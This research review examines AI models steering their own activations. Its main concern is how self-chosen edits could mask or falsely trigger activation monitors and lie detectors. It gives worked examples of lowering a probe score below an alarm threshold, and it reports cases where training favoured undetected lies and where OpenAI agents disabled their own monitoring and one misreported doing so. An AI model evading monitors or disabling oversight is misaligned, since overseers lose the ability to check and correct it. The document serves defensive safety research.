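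If a model steered itself with a vector made from descriptions of cautious people, it would describe itself as more cautious about a gamble, but its choices would hardly change. A vector made from its own choices could make it more cautious, with little sign of the change in its answers about itself. To check whether an edit had worked, the model would have to compare test decisions made with and without it. Those decisions would need to resemble the real task closely, because vectors made from choices in one of two gambling tasks kept only 7% of their effect in the other.

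Kocielnik and colleagues chose all the edits and studied only one trait, using single decisions instead of long tasks.

A model might be able to read its own activations and still be unable to predict which edit will work. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained probes for several traits in a Qwen model that could use tools. The probes for risk-taking and for eagerness to use tools were almost equally accurate, but the vector from the tool probe raised the number of tool calls per task from about 1.3 to 4.3, while the risk vector mostly stopped the model from acting. Steering towards autonomy, Yap's most effective edit, did nothing when it began only after the model had read the prompt. A model that started steering itself after reading a task might therefore be too late, unless the software ran the prompt through it again. Yap,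 not the model, chose these edits, and the model's unusual architecture may explain the timing result.

### Training the effect of steering into the weights

The clearest gains in reasoning come from a method that uses steering only during training. Lu and colleagues derived a maths vector by contrasting quick, correct solutions with all other attempts, then used the vector to train a second copy of the same model. They call this *activation-conditioned self-distillation*.

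The *teacher* is a frozen copy of the model that runs with the steering vector. The *student* starts as an identical copy without it. The student writes a solution, and at every token the teacher, given the same text so far, calculates its own probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

sum over tokens v of p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)),

with a cap on each term so that no single token dominates. After training, the student runs alone with no steering.

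The average accuracy of a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters on four sets of competition maths problems rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, compared with 70.8% for reinforcement learning on final answers. The four other models gained 2.2 to 4.7 points. In programming, the share of problems that the DeepSeek model solved at least once in 12 attempts rose from 65.7% to 70.9%, but its success rate on a single attempt rose only from 49.6% to 51.0%. Training with a random or reversed vector lowered maths accuracy, so the vector's direction mattered.

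The model produced the attempts, but a program checked the answers and a fixed procedure built the vector from the results. The researchers set the length limit for a quick solution and chose the layer and strength by testing them on separate problems. This is therefore not self-steering, despite the "self" in its name.

The training may also affect how the model expresses doubt. In passages where the student was estimating its uncertainty, the teacher made words such as "probably" and "perhaps" less likely and words such as "wait" more likely. Lu and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration. The student may have become more accurate and still express too little doubt about its remaining mistakes. Because the change is in the student's weights, a user could not undo it by switching the steering off.

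## How later computation undoes or compounds an edit

After software edits an activation, later layers process the edited vector, later tokens attend to cached keys and values computed from it, and the model reads the text it has written so far. This later computation can counteract the edit, as when a model drifts off topic and then corrects itself. It can also build on the edit, which would matter most if a self-steering model chose each edit under the influence of the last one.

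### Getting back on topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet. They steered the models towards an irrelevant SAE feature, such as one for culinary terms, by adding the feature's direction at every token of the answer. Weak steering did almost nothing and strong steering produced nonsense, so they tuned the strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored each attempt and counted a new one whenever the model openly started again, with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right".

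In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, said it had made a mistake, and began again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

This model started again in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller Llama and Gemma models each improved in under 1%. No model started again in any of the 7,892 trials without steering. The team tested only one large model, so they can't say whether size, architecture or training explains the difference. The effect doesn't depend on SAE features, since vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

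To find features involved in recovery, the team shuffled Llama's unsteered answers to follow the wrong questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs, and removed those features' contributions while steering the model.

| Llama 3.3 70B, steered off topic | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% |
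| 26 associated features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random features removed, matched for activity | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Prompt says to get back on track if it drifts | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but three quarters of the restarts happened without them. A repeat on 20 new questions adds little evidence, because the rate of improvement fell only from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from about 12 answers to 9. Eighteen of the features were more active on mismatched answers and eight on matched ones, and removing either group reduced restarts, so the features don't seem to simply detect irrelevant text.

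### Reading the off-topic text

Signs of steering in the model's activations might trigger a restart, or the off-topic text alone might. To separate these causes, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and prefilled an unsteered model's reply with them. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of trials, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering.

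The text alone can therefore trigger a restart. The rate is lower under steering partly because the team needed long off-topic passages and so left out questions where the model had corrected its answer early. But the difference in success suggests that continued steering makes a good second attempt harder.

Reading earlier text might also explain how the model stays on topic after a restart while the vector is still active. In 447 episodes of recovery, the team used a simpler relevance score to compare three kinds of steered continuation. Continuations with no earlier text scored 8.7 on average. Continuations of an on-topic passage that was written without steering, and was as long as the model's corrected text, scored 30.4. The model's own text after its correction scored 54.5.

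Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The other half might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a better guide than an ordinary on-topic passage, or from some internal resistance to the vector. Selection could also explain part of it, because the team's definition of recovery requires a better second attempt. The natural continuations may therefore all be successes, while the comparison continuations were fresh samples.

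### What recovery means for wanted edits

McKenzie and colleagues point out that the same tendency could protect a model from an attacker's vector or undo a developer's useful one, since the model cannot distinguish the two. Judging by their results, most useful edits would probably survive. In more than 96% of steered answers, even Llama 70B did not openly recover, and the team had excluded abstract features because models struggle to recognise steering towards them as abnormal. A vector for caution is abstract, and a slightly more cautious answer to a medical question is still on topic, so the model would probably not correct it.

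Recovery is also a weak defence against unwanted edits, because a vector that made a model subtly overconfident, for example, would leave little in the text to trigger a restart. Fine-tuning on examples of self-correction doesn't obviously help either. It made Llama 3.1 8B restart more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

However, the count could miss less explicit forms of resistance, such as a steered model gradually returning to its normal tone without mentioning it. The team tried a second AI judge to detect this, but it reported far more recovery than a human rater did, so they didn't rely on it.

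A self-steering model could clear the edit before starting again, which Llama could not do. The gap between 50% and 95% suggests that this would work much better than trying again with the vector still active. It might therefore help to instruct the model to switch off its steering before getting back on track.

### Edits that later steps build on

Some edits fade quickly once cancelled. Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. When they subtracted it early, its effect on the task disappeared. They found no evidence that the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting state of its own.

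Another of their experiments had the opposite result. They fine-tuned models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They changed a model's internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits of equal rank. When the model wrote the whole sequence itself, in one version it followed the altered path about 86% of the time at each of the next three states.

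A single change to a running total halfway through a sum makes every later step start from the wrong number. A self-steering model that altered an intermediate result could affect the rest of its reasoning in the same way, even after it had switched the steering off.

### How one edit can affect the next choice

An edit can also affect a model's later choices by changing its preferences. In the main experiment of *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, a model described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. The researchers steered it towards positive or negative states for one zone only, then turned the steering off and asked where it wanted to continue. More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone.

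Part of this effect came through the text, since a positively steered model wrote more attractive descriptions. To remove that influence, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering and applied the vector only while the software built the KV cache for one zone. The visible conversation was then identical in every condition, but the model's choice still shifted with the strength of the steering. They found clear effects through the cache in five of seven models, and steering with random directions had much less influence.

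The preference seems to attach to the zone's name. The model's choice shifted about as much when the steered passages described a visit by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visit. The model also predicted that someone else who had never been to either zone would have a similar preference.

A model might come to value the name of a steering tool in the same way, so that a pleasant first use would make it favour that tool. No experiment has shown this, and the model in Berg and Kaiser's test with tools made little use of positive steering.

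There is also evidence from a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Berg and Kaiser say that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotions in the model that influence its preferences and other behaviour.

Steering can also affect whether a model makes harmful choices. Tagliabue and colleagues gave their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a choice between a button that would delete photos of the user's children and one that did nothing. It chose to delete the photos in 75% of trials under the pain vector, 13% under random directions and none without steering. When the alternative was to delete the user's spam folder, it chose to delete the photos 94% of the time. Its accuracy on factual questions was unchanged, so a test of general knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

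On 52% of prompts, the steered model named the harmful button both when the researchers asked which was better to press and when they asked which was worse, so its answers don't mean that it preferred harm. For self-steering, this may be just as serious as a preference for harm. If an edit can damage a model's ability to compare two buttons, it might also damage its ability to compare two further edits, although nobody has tested this.

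The result also depended heavily on the steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal. Insulting or gaslighting the model also activates the pain direction, but when users did this without steering, the model never chose the deletion button in 560 trials. Steering may therefore exaggerate how much the same direction matters in ordinary use.

### A toy model of feedback

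Suppose a model chooses a steering strength s in each round, and the current strength affects the next choice by a constant multiplier g:

s_next = g × s.

As an illustration, if g is 1.3, a strength of 1 grows to 1.3, 1.7, 2.2, 2.9 and then 3.7 over five rounds. If g is 0.7, it shrinks to 0.17 over the same number of rounds. A tendency to choose a slightly higher strength each time can therefore matter more than the initial strength.

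Even with a multiplier below 1, an edit's strength may not return to zero if something keeps adding to it. Suppose a frustrating user leads the model to add 1 to the strength in every round, so that s_next = 0.7s + 1. The strength then settles at 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3.

Researchers could estimate g by imposing several starting strengths, asking the model to choose the next strength each time, and comparing its choice with the strength they imposed. No published experiment appears to have done this. Berg and Kaiser's model removed strong negative steering more often than weak, which looks like damping. The repeat dosing by UK AISI's smaller model looks more like growth, unless it was only repetition.

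In practice, the multiplier would not stay constant for long, because a heavily steered model may be unable to write its next command. It could also differ between concepts. A model that had steered itself towards confidence might check its work less, while one steered towards doubt might reverse the change too readily. These are guesses, but experiments could test them.

### When a feature has the wrong label

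Feedback can strengthen the wrong concept if an edit doesn't target the intended one. This can happen with an SAE feature because its label is only a guess based on the texts that activate it, and turning the feature up may have a different effect from the one the label suggests.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the small model Qwen3-1.7B using a feature labeled as concerning disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity included such a disclaimer. When they turned the feature up to the top of their range, none did. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, turning a similar feature down replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we", and the text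 stayed coherent.

If the Qwen model steered itself with this feature to get more disclaimers, it would produce fewer, and might respond by turning the feature up again. Checking the result with the same feature would make things worse, because steering itself raises the feature's reading, so the edit would seem to be working while the disclaimers disappeared. To catch the mistake, the model would have to check its behaviour or use a different decoder.

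It's unclear how common such reversals are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, because the strengths that changed the model's style had already damaged its text. Standard checks for repetitive or very short answers often missed this damage, even in some settings where the variety of the model's vocabulary had fallen to a third of normal. A monitor that turns off steering when text breaks down could miss it too.

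A model could also test several edits separately, find no harm, and still get a bad result from combining them. When Qwen wrote recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, suppressing any one of three features left the content intact, but suppressing all three sometimes replaced it with placeholder words. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount.

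Tagliabue and colleagues also found misleading labels. Features labelled "pain and suffering" in three models often encoded something else, so the team built their own vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the effect of steering can vary with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what the experimenter intended. A label may therefore be accurate in only some conversations.

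Better feature selection should solve part of this problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly reflect the input from those that mainly affect the output, and gives an efficient way to find features that work for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replaced the labelling method behind Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. With the new labels, SAE steering performed about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, far better than earlier tests had suggested. Researchers should probably check labels by steering with the features, at several strengths and in different contexts, before giving those labels to a self-steering model.

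### Training on text written under steering

An edit can outlast a conversation if developers train a model on text that the steered model wrote. The newly trained model can pick up the effect even if the text never mentions the steered concept. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model with a preference for owls could pass it on to a student model trained on lists of numbers the teacher had written, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

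In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a steering vector to bias a teacher model toward a chosen animal. They had the teacher write lists of random three-digit numbers, discarded any list that contained anything else, and trained an unsteered copy of the model on 10,000 of the rest. This student became more likely to name the chosen animal as its favourite. Its activations also shifted in the direction of the teacher's vector, mainly at the layers where they had steered the teacher. When they subtracted the vector from the teacher's activations instead of adding it, the student's shift generally reversed.

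The team also used vectors for statements such as "AI is superior to humans". The student gave these statements a higher probability but still seldom wrote them. When the researchers froze the model and trained a single new vector on the number lists, the new vector was close to the original, so the lists contained more information about the bias than the student's answers showed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that students also learned random vectors, although their behaviour shifted towards a recognisable trait only if the vector represented one. A wrong label would not prevent this transfer, because the student would learn whatever direction the software had applied.

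Researchers disagree about when the transfer happens. Blank and colleagues found that it needed an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and that it was weaker when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on. Morgulis and Hewitt produced it without such an optimiser, and also when training all the weights, perhaps because they had trained their vectors specifically to produce the bias.

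The two teams' results agree more on steered teachers than on prompted ones. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students of steered teachers imitated the vector at the layer where the researchers had applied it, but students of teachers prompted to prefer an animal did not. Blank and colleagues found a shared vector in the prompted case as well. The way each team made its vector may partly explain the disagreement. Blank and colleagues used the effect of the prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about the animal.

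If a developer trained a self-steering model's successor on the model's conversations, the successor could start with some of the old steering in its weights. If it learned 80% of a vector's effect and then also applied the full vector, as the old model did, the total would be 1.8 times the original strength. This is an inference from separate findings, since no published experiment has tested whether a model's self-chosen steering carries over to its successor.

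The hidden route works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, so a successor trained from scratch should be less exposed to it. But ordinary conversations would contain visible signs of the steering, such as a more confident tone, and any model could learn from those.

### Persona vectors as a safeguard

A *persona vector* is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy. Software can construct the vector from a written description of the trait, a method Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using persona vectors, besides ordinary steering, to monitor a model's traits, flag training examples likely to change them, and prevent such changes during training.

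The last use adds the unwanted trait's vector to the model being trained, whereas in the danger just described, the vector is added to the teacher that writes the training text. Suppose fitting the training text requires a reading 2 units above normal along the sycophancy direction. An ordinary student would have to learn those 2 units in its weights. If software adds them during training, the weights don't need to change in that direction, and the reading returns to normal when the software stops. With a steered teacher, the text reflects the 2 units but nothing supplies them to the student, so it learns them.

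In principle, a self-steering model could upset this balance by leaving its edits on during training. If it added 3 units when fitting the training text required only 2, training might adjust the weights to subtract 1. The model would then seem less sycophantic than before once the steering stopped, and a developer who tested it only with the steering on would miss the change.

Screening the training text may not catch hidden steering either. The method in the textbook compares a training example's activations with the model's usual ones along a persona direction. Hadley and Gultepe analysed the parent model's activations on steered number lists and found no trace of the teacher's vector. They found a trace in the gradients, which describe how training on the lists would change the model. Checking gradients takes more computation, so it would be simpler for developers to log every steering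 command and exclude the affected text from training.

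## What self-steering does to monitors that read activations

A model can evade a monitor that reads its text if it writes harmless-looking reasoning. To evade a monitor that reads its activations, it would have to change what those activations encode, and Baldelli and colleagues point out that such monitors work only if models can't do this. Developers already rely on that assumption. Kowalski and colleagues report that leading AI companies use activation probes as safeguards, citing documents that include one about Google's Gemini and one about OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

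A steering tool undermines this assumption, because software changes the activations whenever the model calls the tool. Even if the model has no information about the monitor, an edit it makes for a harmless reason can change the monitor's score.

### An edit that silences an alarm by accident

Take a monitor that computes the dot product of the activation with a direction u of length 1 and raises an alarm if this score is above 3. A state that the monitor should catch scores 3.5. The model then steers itself for another purpose, such as sounding calmer, using a vector v of length 1 at strength 2. If the cosine similarity between v and u is −0.4, then

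new score = 3.5 + 2 × (−0.4) = 2.7,

and there is no alarm. Any strength of 1.25 or more would have been enough to silence it.

The lower score doesn't show whether the model has become safer. If later layers use the direction u to produce the unsafe behaviour, the edit has weakened that behaviour a little. If they don't, the behaviour could continue as before despite the lower score.

Steering can just as easily cause a false alarm. With a cosine similarity of +0.4, the same strength would raise a harmless state from 2.5 to 3.3 and trigger the monitor. A developer who saw many false alarms might raise the threshold to 3.6, and the monitor would then miss the original state even without an edit.

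The effects on a monitor above the edited layer are much harder to predict. Ong, Sim and colleagues (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the resulting text for 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points.

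Cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often are not. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. An edit's similarity to the refusal direction also didn't predict how it affected refusals, so a developer can't conclude that an edit is safe just because its similarity to a safety direction is low.

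The forum post *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* gives an example of a harmful side effect. Steering towards automated grading led to misaligned behaviour, but steering away from the idea of a human grader did not, even though the vectors for the two kinds of grader had a cosine similarity of about 0.8.

Ong and colleagues' results make accidental masking plausible, but they don't show how often an alarm would fail, because the study measured what models wrote but not monitors' scores.

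### Accident, intention and training pressure

A masked score of 2.7 doesn't show why the model made the edit. The model may have chosen it for an unrelated purpose, as in the example, or to lower the score. Training may also have rewarded low scores and made the edit a habit, without the model representing the monitor at all.

Accidental masking can occur when the direction a model steers along happens to overlap with the direction a monitor reads, so it takes no skill or intent. A developer of a self-steering model would probably meet this problem before the others. No published experiment appears to have measured it directly. UK AISI's models steered themselves freely, but the monitor in those experiments checked for broken text and did not read activations.

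More direct tests of deliberate hiding have found only weak evidence for it. No model that Baldelli and colleagues tested lowered the monitors' scores on average when told to, and the low scores that Kowalski and colleagues found may mean only that the concept was absent. Kowalski and colleagues add that they openly told the models to suppress a concept, so anyone reading the conversation would notice. Deception may also be harder to control than the simple concepts they tested, because it may be spread more widely through a model's activations. But a model that can adjust how strongly it represents a concept might in principle keep a signal just below a monitor's threshold.

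A steering tool could make deliberate hiding easier, since the model would only need to choose a suitable vector. If it saw only the vectors' names, it would have to guess which ones overlapped with the monitor. If it also saw its monitor scores, it might learn from them, as the better writers did in the neurofeedback experiments. This is a good reason not to show a self-steering model its scores.

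The evidence is strongest for training pressure. Baldelli and colleagues note research showing that fine-tuned models can evade monitors they have not encountered before. Ordinary training with a lie detector can also leave a model deceptive. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes training several Llama 3 models on simulated human preferences using a lie detector. The models became more honest when the detector caught most lies, but ended up deceptive when it missed many.

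In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) scaled up a method in which a lie detector selects answers for expensive human reviewers to check. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The detector could not have missed so many lies if it still caught 99% of them after training, so training had presumably favoured the kinds of lies it missed.

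The same could happen with edits. Suppose developers reward a self-steering model for answers that pass the monitor. In the example, the calming edit lowers the state's score from 3.5 to 2.7, which is enough to pass and earn the reward. Training would then make the edit more common, although the model originally chose it only to sound calmer. No published experiment appears to have tested this either.

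### How well monitors work without any pressure

Monitors can fail even if nothing is pushing the model to evade them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on two kinds of lies. For the first, they prompted models to give false answers to trivia questions the models could answer correctly. For the second, they fine-tuned two Qwen models into 13 versions that each hid something. One version believed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly at maths questions in English. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that had come to believe its false statement would not be lying.

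Two of the detectors are activation probes. The Apollo probe reads activations throughout the answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads them when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. A third detector uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a lie above an honest answer.

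| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. Much of the failure came from the threshold. The team had set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers, and that setting did not carry over to trained lies. This is worrying for self-steering because an edit can also move scores relative to a fixed threshold.

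The two probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted models to hide the user's gender instead of training them to, the Apollo probe still scored near chance, so it probably doesn't work for this type of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning was best at detecting trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the comparison favours it, because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Across 31 open models, all the detectors, including probes, tended to work better on prompted lies when the model was more capable.

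Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result for the Apollo probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. When Cooney and colleagues fixed a problem in the code that set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Probes can also respond to the wording or setting of a text instead of the concept they are supposed to detect. Baldelli and colleagues link the drift in their monitors' scores to this known weakness. In EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective*, a review of a lie-detection contest, each of the five linear probes was significantly inverted on at least one unfamiliar dataset, so a higher score there pointed towards honesty.

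Similar problems affect detectors that don't read activations. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues used text embeddings to look for models deliberately underperforming. Their detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

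Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma models to judge whether they had lied. The AUC was 0.95 for types of lies in the training data but only 0.70 to 0.75 for new types. Success depended on surface similarity between the training lies and the new ones. A detector trained on models that denied they could read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

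A monitor that relies on such cues would be especially easy to disturb with an edit. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, a single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in side effects, and that pattern was mostly the difference between long, detailed answers and short ones. If a monitor had learned to associate long explanations with deception, an edit for brevity could lower the monitor's deception score without making the model more honest.

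### Reading activations before the edit

The software that applies an edit can pass the activation to the monitor first. In the example, the monitor would read 3.5 and raise the alarm, and the software could still apply the model's calming edit afterwards.

If a model made every edit at the same layer, a monitor could read that layer just before each edit, and traces of earlier edits in the KV cache would not affect the reading, because an edit changes the cache only at higher layers. If the model could edit several layers, the monitor would have to read at or below the lowest one, before any edit there. Text written under steering could still affect the reading, since the model processes that text at every layer. The early reading also can't reveal a concept that the edit introduces, so the monitor would need a second reading after the edit.

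Some concepts may not be readable as early as the edited layer. For those, a developer could run the same text through an unsteered copy of the model and monitor that copy at a higher layer, which would roughly double the computation. UK AISI did something similar as an experimental control when it removed steering from the cache to compare a model's answers.

Nobody appears to have tested early readings as protection against self-steering. Kowalski and colleagues have proposed the related idea of placing probes at depths where models have little control over their activations. In their tests, control was concentrated in the second half of the network. But a steering tool might work at any layer, so a developer would also have to restrict which layers it could edit.

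### Logging every edit

A complete log would solve the example exactly. It would show a strength of 2 along v, and the developer could subtract the known shift from the monitor's score:

2.7 − 2 × (−0.4) = 3.5.

For a monitor at a higher layer, the developer could not recover the score this way but would know which conversations to examine. UK AISI has tried logging, and its published transcripts include the models' tool calls, but it did not use those calls to correct a monitor's scores.

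A log is useful only if it is complete, and an independent check could look for edits missing from it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) derives how easily a linear detector could find an added vector:

signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Here Σ describes how activations normally vary from prompt to prompt. If the variation along v is independent of the other directions and has standard deviation σ, the ratio is α/σ. An edit of strength 2 would be easy to detect if σ = 0.5, which gives a ratio of 4, and hard to detect if σ = 4, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The derivation assumes that normal variation follows a bell curve and that the detector already has the vector. With a fixed menu of 40 vectors, a developer could run one detector for each, but a tool that accepted any vector would make the search much harder.

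This check would be of little use if the model changed its activations without the tool, for example by concentrating on a concept, because there would be no log entry or fixed vector to look for.

### Limiting the menu and the strength

A maximum strength of 1 would protect the monitor in the example, since the score would fall only to 3.1, but it would not protect the monitor if the score started at 3.2. Two calming vectors at strength 1 could also lower the score as much as one at strength 2, unless the limit applied to their total strength. A strict limit might make the tool useless, since the vectors Shih and colleagues tested did almost nothing when they were the size of natural changes in activation.

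Restricting the menu could work better. The developer could leave out vectors that point away from the monitor's direction, or remove the overlap from each one. The calming vector would become v + 0.4u, which has no overlap with u and is 92% as long as v, so the score would stay at 3.5. But this protects only one monitor at one layer, and Ong and colleagues' results show that a small overlap does not rule out side effects later.

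Ong and colleagues offer a way to screen vectors for those later effects. Using only unsteered text, they fit a map of how a change at one layer spreads to a higher layer, then apply a probe for each behaviour to the predicted change. For effects the method flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. That is accurate enough to help decide which vectors to test first, but not to approve a menu without testing it.

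Of these limits, only the restricted menu has been tested much, in UK AISI's experiments. The default doses did not cap the steering strength, and the team had not chosen them to protect an activation monitor.

### Separating the editor from the checker

UK AISI has also tried a separate monitor that could clear a model's edits. In the example, though, separation alone would not help, because an independent monitor would still read 2.7 if it received the activation after the edit. It would also need the earlier reading or the log.

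Separation matters more for a model that can change the software around it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring by changing ordinary software, not by editing activations. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent doing a repair on October 3 turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the chat program Slack, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts. OpenAI discovered the other case on October 6. An agent moving a program had removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

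The first agent ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and the second on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases. OpenAI has not determined whether the two agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

If OpenAI could not settle this for ordinary software changes, telling accidental masking from deliberate hiding in a list of steering commands would probably be even harder. A self-steering model should therefore have no permission to change the monitor, the log or the code that connects them, and developers shouldn't rely on the model's own account of what it changed.

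### Keeping monitor scores out of training

If low monitor scores bring no reward, training does not directly encourage the model to calm its activations in ways that avoid setting off the monitor. Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers not train models against activation monitors, because such training might hide the models' control over their activations instead of removing it.

Developers have tried a similar rule for written reasoning. OpenAI aims not to grade its models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it has reported doing so by accident with several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear sign that their reasoning had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are difficult to measure. The rule is hard to follow perfectly, but a few lapses need not do serious harm. OpenAI's experience doesn't show how much accidental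 training on activation scores would matter.

The rule has a drawback, because training with a good enough lie detector made the Llama models more honest. But the activation probes that Cooney and colleagues tested were poor at detecting trained lies, and training with a detector that missed many lies left the Llama models deceptive. For now, the scores seem more valuable for oversight than as a training signal.

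Scores can also enter training indirectly. Suppose a developer deletes every conversation that the monitor flags and trains the next model on the rest. The developer would delete a conversation that scores 3.5 but keep the same conversation if the calming edit lowered its score to 2.7. The next model would learn from the masked example, even though nobody rewarded a low score. Excluding steered text from training would prevent this too, if the log of edits was complete.
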